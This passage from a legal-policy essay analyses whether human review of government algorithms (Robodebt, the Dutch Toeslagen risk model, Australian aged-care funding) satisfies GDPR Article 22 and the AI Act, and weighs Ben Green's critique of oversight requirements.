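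It is less clear whether Article 22 would have prohibited the scheme. Section 6A authorised automated decisions, and recipients could appeal. But the European exception also requires suitable safeguards, including human intervention, and DHS had left the compliance team's phone number off its letters. A court could reasonably have found the scheme's safeguards inadequate. The AI Act would not have covered the scheme, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people have written.

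In the Dutch case, the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) concluded in 2020 that decisions on flagged claims were not solely automated because a caseworker checked them. The authority's view is defensible, since the caseworker could approve the claim. Under the 2023 SCHUFA ruling, however, the risk score itself might count as a decision, made before the caseworker's check.

The answer depends partly on what share of high scores led to a lower benefit, which nobody has published for the whole period. The score looks much like SCHUFA's if caseworkers cut or ended the benefit in nearly every flagged case, but not if they cleared half of the claims. The CJEU's argument about closing a gap between organisations is also weaker here, because Toeslagen both scored and decided the claims itself.

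The withheld payment is a better basis for a challenge. Before any caseworker opened the file, a high score could delay a new applicant's money or hold back an increase for weeks. Under the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, a decision "may include a measure". A parent could argue that the delay was such a measure and that software alone had imposed it. The state would reply that a temporary hold only prepares for a decision, though a month without the money can seriously affect a low-income family paying childcare fees.

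If that argument succeeded, Dutch law would probably not exempt the model. It lets authorities make some solely automated decisions in the public interest, but that exception excludes profiling. The argument could also cover only the model's use from May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, although the model started in 2013.

The aged-care delegate has the formal power to approve care but cannot choose a different ongoing funding level. Under the European guidelines, a reviewer needs authority to change the decision, so the delegate's approval of the funding level looks like a token gesture. The delegate can also refuse approval or send back incorrect answers, but neither power allows the delegate to choose a different level.

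The government would have a better argument if it pointed to the assessor, who may spend three hours with the applicant and uses judgement in answering the questions. Under the UK's wording, a court would have to decide whether this is involvement "in the taking of the decision" or only in preparing the information for it. The second reading seems more natural because the assessor cannot choose the level either, but no court has settled this.

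Aged care also shows why the AI Act needs both of its duties, since a developer could satisfy the design rule while its customer made the override useless. The tool's override button goes some way towards meeting Article 14's requirement that people be able to reverse an output, but the department's restrictions on the button deny staff the authority that the Act requires organisations to give them.

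### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

All of these tests rest on the belief that a suitable person with suitable powers can oversee an algorithm. Ben Green, a technology policy scholar (not the crash consultant Marc Green), disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022).

Green examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some require that people be free to override the computer, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. He compared what the policies require of people with the results of experiments on how people respond to an algorithm's advice, and concluded that most people cannot meet the requirements.

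He argues that the policies are therefore worse than useless. An agency can adopt an algorithm too inaccurate or unfair to use alone by promising that a person will catch its mistakes. When the person fails, the agency and the software company can blame that person, much like what Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

Two of the cases support Green's argument about legitimacy. The Dutch state relied on the caseworker's role to distinguish selecting a claim from deciding it, and Australia's aged care minister said there had always been human oversight when defending an algorithm that staff cannot overrule. Robodebt fits less well, because the government introduced the online system with hardly any reviewers. It defended the system by claiming that the way it assessed income had not changed, so officials can evidently find other ways to make a flawed system look acceptable.

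A strict duty of review might have stopped Robodebt, but a duty that officers could meet with a click would not have. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. If the law had required an officer to look for each recipient's actual fortnightly earnings, the scheme would have been far more expensive and probably much smaller.

The evidence that people cannot oversee algorithms also has exceptions. For example, hotline workers in Allegheny County could judge a case without the risk score, and they followed the score less often when it was wrong. Green is right that a law cannot create this ability by requiring it. But his evidence does not show that reviewers with independent information and real authority are useless, so it supports demanding better review more than it supports abandoning review.

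Defenders of human review also value having someone who must answer for the decision. *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from an Australian Senate committee's inquiry into AI, reports broad support for human involvement and accountability, especially where a decision could seriously affect someone's rights or wellbeing. Sandra Johnson, a doctor, told the inquiry that the law should protect doctors from blame for machines whose algorithms they did not fully understand. Her concern is close to Green's, because it is unfair to hold people responsible if they could not have known the machine was wrong.

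Accountability does not always require a reviewer on every case. Section 6A makes the secretary responsible for a computer's decision even if no member of staff has seen it. A reviewer adds a further check when they can explain why they accepted the result in a particular case and correct it if the explanation fails, but a clerk who clicks "confirm" every ten seconds cannot do either.

Green would move the main responsibility from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. This could delay useful systems, and public approval does not guarantee that a system is sound. But DHS would have had trouble meeting the first requirement,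 because its own 2014 analysis had shown how rarely averaging matched a manual calculation.
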